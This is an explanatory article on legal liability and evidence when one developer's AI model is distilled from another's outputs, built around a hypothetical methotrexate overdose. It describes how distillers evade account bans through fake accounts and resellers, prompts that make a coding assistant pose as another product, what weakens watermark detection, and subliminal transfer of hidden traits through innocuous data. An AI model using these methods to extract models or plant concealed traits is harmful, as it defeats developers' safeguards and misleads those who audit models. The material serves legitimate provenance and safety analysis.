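# Responsibility for harm caused by AI models trained on another developer's outputs

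## How one developer's model is trained on another's outputs

Distillation is training one AI model, the student model, on the outputs of another, the teacher model. Developers distil mainly to save money. Training on a strong model's answers passes on a good part of what that model can do, and collecting the answers costs far less than repeating the research and training behind them. Often one company owns both models and uses distillation to make a smaller version of its large model for customers. The legal difficulty begins when the models belong to different companies (the teacher developer and the student developer) and the student model injures someone. The student developer built and sold that model, but the teacher developer may have shaped the harmful behaviour and may not know that the student model exists.

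Little law directly addresses responsibility for harm caused by models trained on another developer's outputs, so a concrete example helps. Suppose a company called Alder trains a large language model using 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP, the usual unit of training compute) and sells access to it online. A smaller company, Birch, has a base model with 70 billion weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Birch trained it on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, using about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Birch then obtains 400,000 questions with answers from Alder's model, including 6,000 about drug doses. It trains the base model on these exchanges and sells the resulting model, called the student. Both companies do business in the United States and the European Union.

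A clinic, the deployer, uses Birch's student model to draft medication instructions. A doctor there prescribes the arthritis drug methotrexate, 15 mg once a week. The student drafts an instruction to take 15 mg once a day, and a nurse approves it without checking it against the prescription. Six days later the patient is in hospital with bone marrow damage, and the loss comes to $1 million. Nobody yet knows whether Alder's model ever made the same mistake.

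### What the student learns from

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. The original form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, set it out, training reduces a sum over every position t in a text, averaged over many texts:

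L = Σₜ D(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

Here qₜ is the teacher's set of probabilities for the next token, pₜ is the student's, and D measures how far apart they are, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, after the words "take 15 mg once a", Alder's model might give 90% to "week", 8% to "day" and 2% to "month", while Birch's gives 50%, 40% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.4) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.1), or about 0.37, and each training step adjusts Birch's weights to reduce it. Developers often first flatten both sets of probabilities using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 2, Alder's probabilities become roughly 69%, 21% and 10%, and the student learns more about which wrong answers are nearly plausible under the teacher's probabilities.

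This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which an outside company usually cannot get because commercial services typically return only text. Outsiders train on question-and-answer pairs instead. Birch writes a set of questions, or has a model generate thousands from a few handwritten ones. Birch then sends them to Alder's model, saves the replies, removes duplicates and garbled answers, and trains its base model to reproduce the rest. In the formula, the token that the teacher happened to write now has a probability of 1, and every other token has 0. If that token was "week", the student's loss is −ln 0.5, about 0.69, and training makes "week" more likely. If the teacher happened to write "day", training makes "day" more likely instead. Over many samples of the same question, the student's probabilities move toward Alder's actual 90–8–2 split. Over one or two samples they may not, so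 the student can learn the wrong answer even from a teacher that is right nine times in ten.

This training takes little computation. Birch's 400,000 exchanges, at 2,000 tokens each, total 800 million tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, three passes over them take about 10²¹ FLOP, one five-thousandth of the computation used to train the base model.

The saved text can also include reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models write before they answer. Reasoning is valuable to a student developer because it shows a method that may carry over to other subjects. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) cites the company's experiments, in which distilled models gained dangerous biological or cyber capabilities from exchanges that contained little about either subject. If that is right, Birch's 394,000 exchanges about other things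 cannot simply be ignored in a dispute about a dose. However, Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "learnability gap", in which small student models gain more from the short working of a modest teacher than from the long working of a strong one.

A teacher can also serve as a judge. Birch's model writes several answers to each question, Alder's model scores or ranks them, and further training makes the high-scoring kind of answer more likely. An advantage of this method is that the student gets corrections on its own mistakes, whereas a student that has seen only the teacher's text may go astray when it has to continue its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model, as the source of reward in training by having it grade answers against a rubric. Judging can leave very little of the teacher in the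 training data, perhaps only scores beside the student's own answers. The student can still pick up the teacher's errors, because giving high marks to "once a day" can teach that error as effectively as writing it.

Unlike these methods, fine-tuning released weights puts part of Alder's model inside Birch's. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a company that trains those weights further ends up with a product that still contains the original model, somewhat altered, and gets most of its abilities from it. In distillation, the distiller takes neither weights nor source code, and the teacher remains a black box to it, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. A single product can combine the two methods. In January 2025, DeepSeek released small models, each made by training weights published by Alibaba or Meta on text generated by DeepSeek's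 own R1 model.

The difference matters because courts have long dealt with makers whose part sits inside someone else's product, and much less with makers whose product someone else has imitated. It matters in practice too. If Alder corrects an error in its own model, nothing changes in Birch's. Nor is imitation the same as duplication: van Duijn and colleagues cite research in which students matched a teacher's style while lagging on factual accuracy, and other work in which small students failed on rarely mentioned facts. A student may therefore sound as assured as Alder's model about methotrexate and know less about it. (Whether a teacher's safeguards carry over is a separate question; Anthropic maintains that they do not.)

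### How common the practice is

No public count of this practice covers the whole industry, but Elon Musk has partly admitted to it under oath. On April 30, 2026, at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in Oakland, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him whether his AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models* reports that Musk answered that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt took that as a yes, Musk replied, "Partly." Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) describes him as admitting that xAI had done so "to some extent". Musk also said it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own, which could mean testing a finished model against a rival's or feeding the rival's verdicts back into training, which is distillation. The reported exchange does not show how much xAI used, or for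 which model.

The figures on this practice come from companies that say others have distilled their models. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the labs, MiniMax, accounted for most of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google disclosed similar attempts on their models the same month, according to Just Security.

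Later counts were much larger. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic named seven labs and gave figures for five of them.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, February disclosure | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
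| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure |

These figures cover different periods, and Alibaba's count for May to July overlaps with the one in the letter. They are also counts of exchanges that Anthropic observed and attributed, rather than exchanges that ended up in a student's training data. For instance, some of the DeepSeek and Moonshot traffic came from those companies' own customers, whose requests the companies silently passed to Claude for an answer. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of these for training.

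It is even less clear how much the exchanges contributed to the resulting models. In July, Sokhansanj observed that DeepSeek had one of China's strongest models despite only 150,000 reported exchanges, and suggested that its distillation might have been close to what every AI company does. The September figure of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks weakens that inference for DeepSeek's later models, but is little evidence about the earlier ones. In any case, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their influence, since Anthropic reports large gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

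The US government has sided with the companies. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It named six of them, including StepFun, which is not on Anthropic's list, and called distillation the "critical core" of their development. It also described distillation as a legitimate research technique. The advisory's details are not wholly reliable. It dates DeepSeek's collection for the R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, and these were released after that period, in August and September 2025.

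On September 30, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with activity going back to early July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company linked part of the effort to Moonshot, though without hard evidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presented early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. Even if that result holds up, the defences do not affect student models already trained and in use.

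American developers' public reports of this practice are mostly about Chinese labs, often ones they bar from their services, but Musk's testimony suggests that the practice extends well beyond the cases they have reported.

### Four ways to come by the outputs

The legal position depends heavily on how the student developer got its material, even when the technique is the same. Birch could have obtained its 400,000 exchanges in any of four ways.

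Alder may have licensed its outputs, through either a negotiated contract or a public licence. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a public licence that expressly allows others to distil it. If the licence is negotiated, Alder knows who Birch is and can ask what the student model is for, forbid medical use, or warn Birch about doses.

Birch may instead have opened and paid for an account in its own name, then trained its model on the answers in breach of Alder's terms. Van Duijn and colleagues note that most commercial services forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. In this case Alder knows who its customer is but not what the customer is using the answers for. The breach is a matter of contract. Sokhansanj explains that since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, an ordinary breach of terms generally does not violate the Computer Fraud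 and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law.

Using false accounts is more serious. Suppose Birch went through a reseller who opened hundreds of accounts with invented names and stolen cards, and replaced each account Alder closed. Sokhansanj thinks that evading a cut-off in this way could bring civil or even criminal liability under the same Act. In this version, Alder does not know that Birch is involved and has been trying to keep such users out.

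Finally, Birch may have collected the exchanges unknowingly. People post chatbot answers on the web, and others gather them into free datasets, sometimes without recording which model wrote each answer. If Birch downloaded such a dataset, neither company knew of the connection when Birch trained its model.

Campaigns do not always fit into one of these four categories. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged people's conversations with Claude. Such a buyer may never have agreed to the teacher developer's terms. Whether it is more like the user of false accounts or the innocent downloader seems to depend on what it knew about the source. One training set can also mix material from all four categories, which complicates any claim that depends on permission.

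### What the patient would have to show

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless party owed a duty of care. A claimant might argue that Birch was negligent in selling a model for drafting medication instructions without testing it on doses. A claim against Alder would depend largely on what Alder could have foreseen, which is one reason the route the exchanges took matters so much.

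Under strict product liability, a business that sells a defective product is liable for injuries the defect causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Whether a model counts as a product, and whether Alder sold one to anyone relevant, are separate questions.

In most US states, a product is defective if it departs from its intended design, if a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer, or if its warnings are missing or inadequate. Under European law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Every language model makes some errors, so a single wrong answer does not by itself establish a defect under the US design test. The patient would probably need to identify something that Birch could have done differently, such as checking drafted doses against a drug database.

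Causation has two parts. First, the harm must be of a kind connected closely enough to the wrong for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Both companies can contest this by pointing to the nurse's failure to check the draft. Second, the harm must not have happened without the wrong, which may be the harder part to prove against Alder. If Birch's base model, trained in the same way but without any of Alder's answers, would still have written "once a day", then Alder's outputs did not cause the overdose, however Birch obtained them.

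## Proving that a model was trained on another model's outputs

Before the patient's lawyers can claim anything from Alder, they have to show that Birch trained its student model on text from Alder's model. Birch may deny this or may not know. The best evidence is Birch's training records, followed by Alder's account logs, a watermark in Alder's text that carries over to the student, and a statistical comparison of the two models' answers. The weakest evidence is output from the student that identifies it as Alder's model. This order is rough, since a clear watermark match may be stronger evidence than the logs of an account that a reseller opened under a false name.

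### Training records

To fine-tune a model, a developer needs a file of training text, a script that loads it and usually a configuration file that lists the datasets. If Birch still has these, they can establish whether it trained on another model's outputs without any statistics. They can also show how many exchanges Birch used and that 6,000 of them concerned drug doses, which no test of the finished model can show. Claimants in the United States can demand such records in pre-trial discovery, and courts can order their disclosure under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

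A request for records should cover code as well as documentation. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that reads a model's official papers, descriptions and code and lists the other models and datasets the model depends on. For four unusually well-documented releases, the system found 1,060 such dependencies, each with a source that a second AI check confirmed. Some dependencies could be identified only from the code. For example, the paper on Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one set of training data in general terms, but a training script lists datasets whose filenames identify two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, as sources.

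The models' own developers did not know about some of these dependencies, so Birch's engineers could sincerely deny using Alder's model and be wrong. But a name in a script is not conclusive, because it may belong to a minor tool that was never used on the training data. If Alder's model only scored Birch's answers, the main evidence would be the script that sent them for scoring.

### Public disclosures and renamed models

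An investigator without access to Birch's files can start from what the law makes developers publish. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template for the summary, providers state whether they generated training data with AI models, and which models on the market they used. If Birch itself queried Alder's model, an accurate summary would name that model. If Birch downloaded the exchanges in a free dataset, they would come under the heading for public datasets, which covers the dataset but not the model that wrote it. California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to state whether they used synthetic data, but not to name the model that produced it. Neither rule would make Birch publish the exchanges or say how many concerned doses.

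Disclosures that go back only one step also omit models used in earlier steps. The description of SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, lists a collection of mathematical web pages among the model's training data. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that the filter used to select those pages was trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3, which the SmolLM3 description does not mention. They regard their count as a lower bound because it includes only what developers have declared somewhere.

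When a company releases a model's weights, later users may drop even the model's name. On November 20, 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, the committees' chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. They consider such derivatives far harder to trace than equipment. The report's first finding is that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, but much of this use is "hard to track".

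The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere built Cursor's Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to a report on Slashdot. Three companies are enough to show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. The investigation also covered possible unauthorized distillation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). However, the warning about renaming applies to copies of a model's weights, not to models trained on its outputs.

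The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the AI components in a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The clinic could use such an inventory to find out whose weights Birch's student started from. The inventory would list Alder only if it also covered training data.

### Account logs

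Alder's logs may contain the questions and answers, with the account and time for each. They are most useful when compared with Birch's training file. If thousands of long answers match word for word, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. By themselves, the logs show only that an account received the text, and a customer who asks 400,000 questions might be testing a product rather than training a model.

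Connecting the account to Birch may be harder. The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI describes intermediaries that automatically hide customers' details, a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and software that switches to another route when a developer blocks one. The agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. These patterns suggest bulk collection but don't identify who is doing it.

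Logs are even weaker evidence if Birch bought other people's conversations with Alder's model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as elusive. Alder's logs would show only ordinary customers asking ordinary questions. If Alder obtained Birch's training file, it could still match the text to its logs, but it would find no account belonging to Birch.

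### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the text, so it can survive when the text is sold or reposted and can no longer be linked to an account. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several next words are equally suitable, a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. A watermarked model instead derives that number from a secret key and the previous few words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* confirms that the watermark also covers text obtained through the company's API, where distillers often collect their material.

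Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that fine-tuning a model on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in it, which they called radioactivity. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes one form of the test. In some watermarking schemes, a key determines which part of the vocabulary is favoured at each step. The examiner feeds watermarked text to the suspect model and counts how often its most likely next token is a favoured one. If half the vocabulary is favoured, a model that was not trained on watermarked text should score about 5,000 in 10,000 independent positions, with a standard deviation of 50. A score of 5,200 is four standard deviations above that, and a score at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 30,000 tests.

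An outsider who can see only the suspect's text has to look for favoured tokens in that text, which is a much weaker test. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a stronger one at Meta. In the example, it would work as follows:

1. Alder gives an examiner its real key, and the examiner generates 999 decoy keys that Alder never used.
2. Alder's model answers a set of questions under each of the 1,000 keys, and Birch's student answers a separate set on the same subject.
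3. For each key's answers, and for the student's, the examiner calculates how the weights of a small third model would have to change to make those answers more likely. Each result is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.
4. The examiner removes the directions that ordinary, unwatermarked models have in common, and measures how closely the student's direction lines up with each key's.

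The test statistic is the real key's rank. If b of the M decoys line up with the student at least as well as the real key does, then

p = (1 + b) / (M + 1)

With 999 decoys, the best possible result is 0.001, which occurs when the real key ranks first. If Birch's student was never exposed to Alder's key, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy, so the probability of this result is one in 1,000. This is the test's false-positive rate, the share of unexposed models that it wrongly flags. The rate follows from the random choice of keys, so it doesn't depend on finding the right unexposed models for comparison.

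Chang and colleagues tried the test on 1,200 student models, built from 24 starting models and trained on mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on the shortest stretch of preceding text, and 45% when it depended on the longest stretch they tried. The older text-only test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. In a separate check, the new test flagged none of 50 students trained only on unwatermarked text.

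These are good results, but conditions in Birch's case could be less favourable in several ways. When watermarked text made up 10% or less of the training data, the test did no better than chance. Alder's 400,000 exchanges would fall below that share if Birch mixed them with four million others. The experiment used only 1,900 training examples, however, so it is unclear whether the share or the absolute number of watermarked examples matters. Further fine-tuning on general reasoning text also cut detection to 1%, at a false-positive rate of 1%, even with the easiest watermark. In that case, an older test that used the student's weights and original training text still detected 82%, which is a reason for a court to order access to both. The largest student tested had 8.2 billion weights, while Birch's has 70 billion.

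The test works best when the questions cover the same subject as the student's training data. With the easiest watermark and a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified all 100 maths-trained students on problems like those in their training data, but only 5% of them on programming and 1% in general chat. An examiner should therefore ask Birch's student about medicines. However, Anthropic notes that watermarks are sparse in factual passages, where only one word is right. A methotrexate instruction has to say "once a week", so most of the evidence would have to come from the explanation around those words.

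Many existing students were also trained on text generated before watermarking began. Claude models launched since August 2, 2026 support watermarking, and Anthropic is adding it to older ones. Anthropic warns that the watermark on one of these older models, Sonnet 4.6, may be unreliable when the customer changes the sampling settings, which a distiller can easily do. Even a clear match would show only that Alder's text reached the student, not whether Birch collected it from Alder or downloaded it from someone else.

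### Comparing the models' answers

Without a watermark, the examiner has to work from resemblance. Sander and colleagues found this difficult in realistic conditions, but the task becomes easier if the examiner also has an earlier version of the student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from each candidate teacher and calculate ℓ, the average of −ln(probability) per token, under the student and under the earlier version. A low ℓ means that the model gives the text a high probability. A candidate's score is

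score = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student)

Suppose that ℓ for Alder's answers is 1.10 under Birch's base model and 0.85 under the student, for a score of 0.25, while ℓ for a rival's answers is 0.88 and 0.80, for a score of 0.08. The student gives the rival's answers a higher probability than Alder's, but so did the base model, perhaps because the rival writes in a plainer style. Training moved the student much further toward Alder's answers than toward the rival's. The test requires token probabilities from both the base model and the student, so a court might have to order Birch to provide them.

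The test identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had made themselves, and from ten candidates for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A ranking always puts one candidate first, even if the true teacher is not on the list, so a first-place rank is not conclusive on its own. Rawat and colleagues therefore also required the leader to beat the runner-up by a set margin. With this requirement, the test detected 13 of the 19 students and six of the seven public models.

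They next removed the true teacher from the list to see whether the test would wrongly identify another model as the teacher. It never did when they had set the margin using other students of the same teacher. When they had set the margin without any of that teacher's students, the test identified a wrong model in five of 19 cases. If nobody has calibrated the test on known students of Alder's model, Birch could reasonably object to the result.

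Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. When the researchers used DeepSeek-R1's final answers without its reasoning, the test's accuracy in identifying the teacher fell to zero. Alder has its own model's reasoning, but an outside investigator may not. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused others of distilling its models, although the code is public.

*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) trains two groups of comparison models, one with the teacher's reasoning and one without it, and calculates which group the suspect model fits better. The two groups separated completely in the paper's early results. The method is promising for a single expensive dispute, since an examiner could build the comparison models from Birch's own base model.

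*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes an older test for fine-tuned copies of a model's weights, not for distillation. The test sends the same short prompts to the suspect model and its possible source, and measures how often their next tokens agree. It reports a match only if they agree significantly more often than the suspect does with each of a set of unrelated control models. On benchmarks with over 600 models, it found 80–90% of the true copies, and 90–95% of its matches were correct. But with only four control models, chosen at random from the more varied benchmark, fewer than 10% of its matches were correct. In Birch's case, the test could check whether the student came from the base model that Birch says it did.

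Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the student developer has not tried to defeat the test. *Stemma* (2026), another method for tracing models through their answers, makes the same assumption. This assumption is doubtful once a dispute has begun.

### Screening many models

A false-positive rate of 1% does not mean that a flagged model is 99% likely to be a student. This matters most when a company has no particular suspect and tests many models, and there can be a very large number to test. According to longform.social, *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, put the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen at over 100,000 on Hugging Face's public site alone.

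Suppose Alder screens 10,000 models, 50 of which were trained on its model's outputs. Its test detects 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's students | 50 | 40 |
| Other models | 9,950 | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 140 |

Only 40 of the 140 flagged models (29%) are students. If Birch's model is one of the 140 and Alder knows nothing else about it, Birch is probably innocent. But if Alder tests only Birch's model, because it already estimates a 50% chance of distillation from its logs, the same positive result raises that chance to about 99%.

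Comparing one student model with many possible teachers creates a similar problem. If none of 20 candidates was the teacher, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Both Nikolić's and Rawat's groups therefore require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### Innocent causes of resemblance

Two models can resemble each other far more than chance would explain even if neither was distilled from the other. They may share training data, as when Alder and Birch both train on the same web page that gives a wrong methotrexate dose. Nikolić and colleagues point out that two independent medical models may also give very similar answers because their subject limits what they can say. The examiner should therefore compare Birch's student with other medical models, not just with general chatbots.

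A shared base model can mislead in the same way. If Alder and Birch had both started from the same public weights, their models would have given similar answers before Birch collected any exchanges. Subtracting the base model's score should remove much of this resemblance. For descendants of released weights, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a test based on the random order of the original model's training examples. Later examples leave a stronger trace in the model. Two companies may well use the same web pages, but they are very unlikely to shuffle them into the same order.

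The hardest cause of a resemblance to rule out is indirect training through a chain of models. Birch might have bought its exchanges from a third company whose own model had learned from Alder's. Birch's student could then resemble Alder's model even though Birch never used any of Alder's text. Adhikesaven and colleagues found chains of up to eight steps. They traced some of the training data for DR Tulu, a research model, to ScholarQA, a tool whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. The main paper on DR Tulu credits OpenAI models with generating the data.

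Rawat and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their test to models with undisclosed teachers. The test ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ ranked near the top. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, the leading candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and the earlier QwQ. OpenAI might have trained GPT-OSS on their outputs, but all of these models may also have inherited something from o1. The researchers call the results preliminary, and those for GPT-OSS are especially doubtful because the only earlier OpenAI model available as a reference was the very old GPT-2 XL.

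### A model that gives another model's name

Birch's student may identify itself as Alder's model when a user asks what it is. This is some evidence of distillation, since the exchanges Birch collected may include Alder's name. However, Birch's base model could have learned the name earlier, from chatbot answers posted on the web. Instructions can also change the name a model gives. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax inserted prompts meant to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, act as though it were a MiniMax product.

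If Birch's model gives the right name, that also proves little, because Birch could replace "Alder" with "Birch" in all 400,000 answers before training. An answer that names Alder is a good reason to ask for Birch's training files, but it is much weaker evidence than the files.

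## Tracing a harmful behaviour to the teacher model

Even if Birch's training file proves that the student learned from 400,000 of Alder's exchanges, the patient still has to show that the wrong dose came from those exchanges. Birch's base model was trained on 12 trillion tokens of web text before it was trained on any of Alder's answers, and some of those pages probably confuse weekly and daily methotrexate. Birch's own training may also have introduced an error where the base model was right. Alder's answers, the web text or Birch's training could have put "once a day" into the clinic's draft, and the draft would look the same in each case.

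### What passes through ordinary answers

The simplest way for a student model to pick up a harmful behaviour is by imitating a teacher's wrong answer. If some of Alder's 6,000 dose answers wrongly describe methotrexate for arthritis as a daily drug, anyone with the file can find them by searching it.

Broader tendencies are harder to spot in a file. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers 10.5% of the time, against 4.9% for the others, and toxic answers 20.3% of the time, against 17.7%. But in one privacy test, they leaked private information in 5% of cases, against 22% for the others. The comparison doesn't separate the teacher's influence from the effect of any further training.

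A capable teacher model does not necessarily produce a safe student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that when students were trained on the safety reasoning of several teachers, their safety depended on which teacher they had, but not in proportion to the teacher's size or ability.

A student developer can also use a teacher to produce behaviour that the teacher's developer never wanted. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models, reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its models to avoid such topics. If so, some of the behaviour may have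 passed through Claude's outputs, even though DeepSeek appears to have chosen it.

### Subliminal learning

Searching the file works only for errors that a reader can recognise. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the main experiment, which goes as follows:

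1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, such as "You love owls." This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. A typical request gives 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more values. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format.
3. They train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
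4. They ask the student, in many different wordings, to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl, although it has trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. The size of the effect varies widely. In Feng and colleagues' version with cats, one student named the cat 87% of the time after training on 25,800 lists, while another student trained on the same lists by a different method did so 3% of the time.

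Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. It concerns a teacher that acquired its trait through training rather than from an instruction (their experiments worked with both). Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be a table of how strongly each of the model's outputs on the number task responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs on that task then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that pulls the student's outputs toward the teacher's changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

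Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it against the direction of the teacher's change. If that change affects the numbers at all, the step moves the student partly in that direction.

For example, take a model with only two weights. Training the teacher to love owls raises its first weight by 3 and its second by 1. On the number task, the model's output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 3 + 2 = 5 higher than the student's. To close this gap, training raises the student's two weights in the proportion 1 to 2. Both weights rise, as the teacher's did, though in different proportions, so training on numbers has moved the student some way toward loving owls.

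Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, point out that the theorem's guarantee covers only the first training step, and only near the shared starting point, while real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens after the first step in a small network. Their teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student started from the same random weights and, without training on any digits, learned only to match three meaningless extra outputs of the teacher on images of random noise. It could then identify 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. About 78% of its training steps pointed very slightly toward the teacher's skill. When the researchers removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%.

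The proof requires the two models to share a starting point. When models are trained separately, the same weight does unrelated jobs in each, so Alder's Δ has no meaning when applied to Birch's weights. Cloud and colleagues tried to pass traits between models with different starting points and failed. Birch trained its base model from scratch, which would seem to rule out subliminal learning from Alder's model.

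### Students with a different base model

Work from 2026 makes that conclusion less certain, although *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) supports it. The researchers traced the effect largely to a single direction in the model's internal activity. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity in this direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity the same way. These directions seem to be specific to each model. When the researchers shifted the activity of the model OLMo along its own direction for a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers that another model, Qwen, had written under the same trait.

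*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a teacher's preference for an animal can transfer between different models. It compared each student with matched students trained on numbers from a model without that preference. The table shows the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any of their comparison students did, and the median gain among the students that met this test.

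| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows are for Pythia, a family of small research models. The effect therefore does not require a shared base model, but it is usually much weaker without one. In one exception, a student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points. However, most of the models had only 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language.

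Transfer between models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But outside developers like Birch usually can't get these probabilities. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores can also transfer traits, though less strongly when the judge comes from a different model family.

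Birch collected ordinary answers rather than numbers, so a variant called phantom transfer is closer to its case. In this variant, a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday questions. The researchers then delete every answer that a filter or an AI judge connects with the preference. A student model trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference, even if it belongs to a different model family. Feng and colleagues report that later work attributes this to subtle traces left in the text, which people and AI judges can often identify. If that is right, the traits most likely to pass from Alder's model to Birch's are also ones that an examiner has some chance of finding in the training file.

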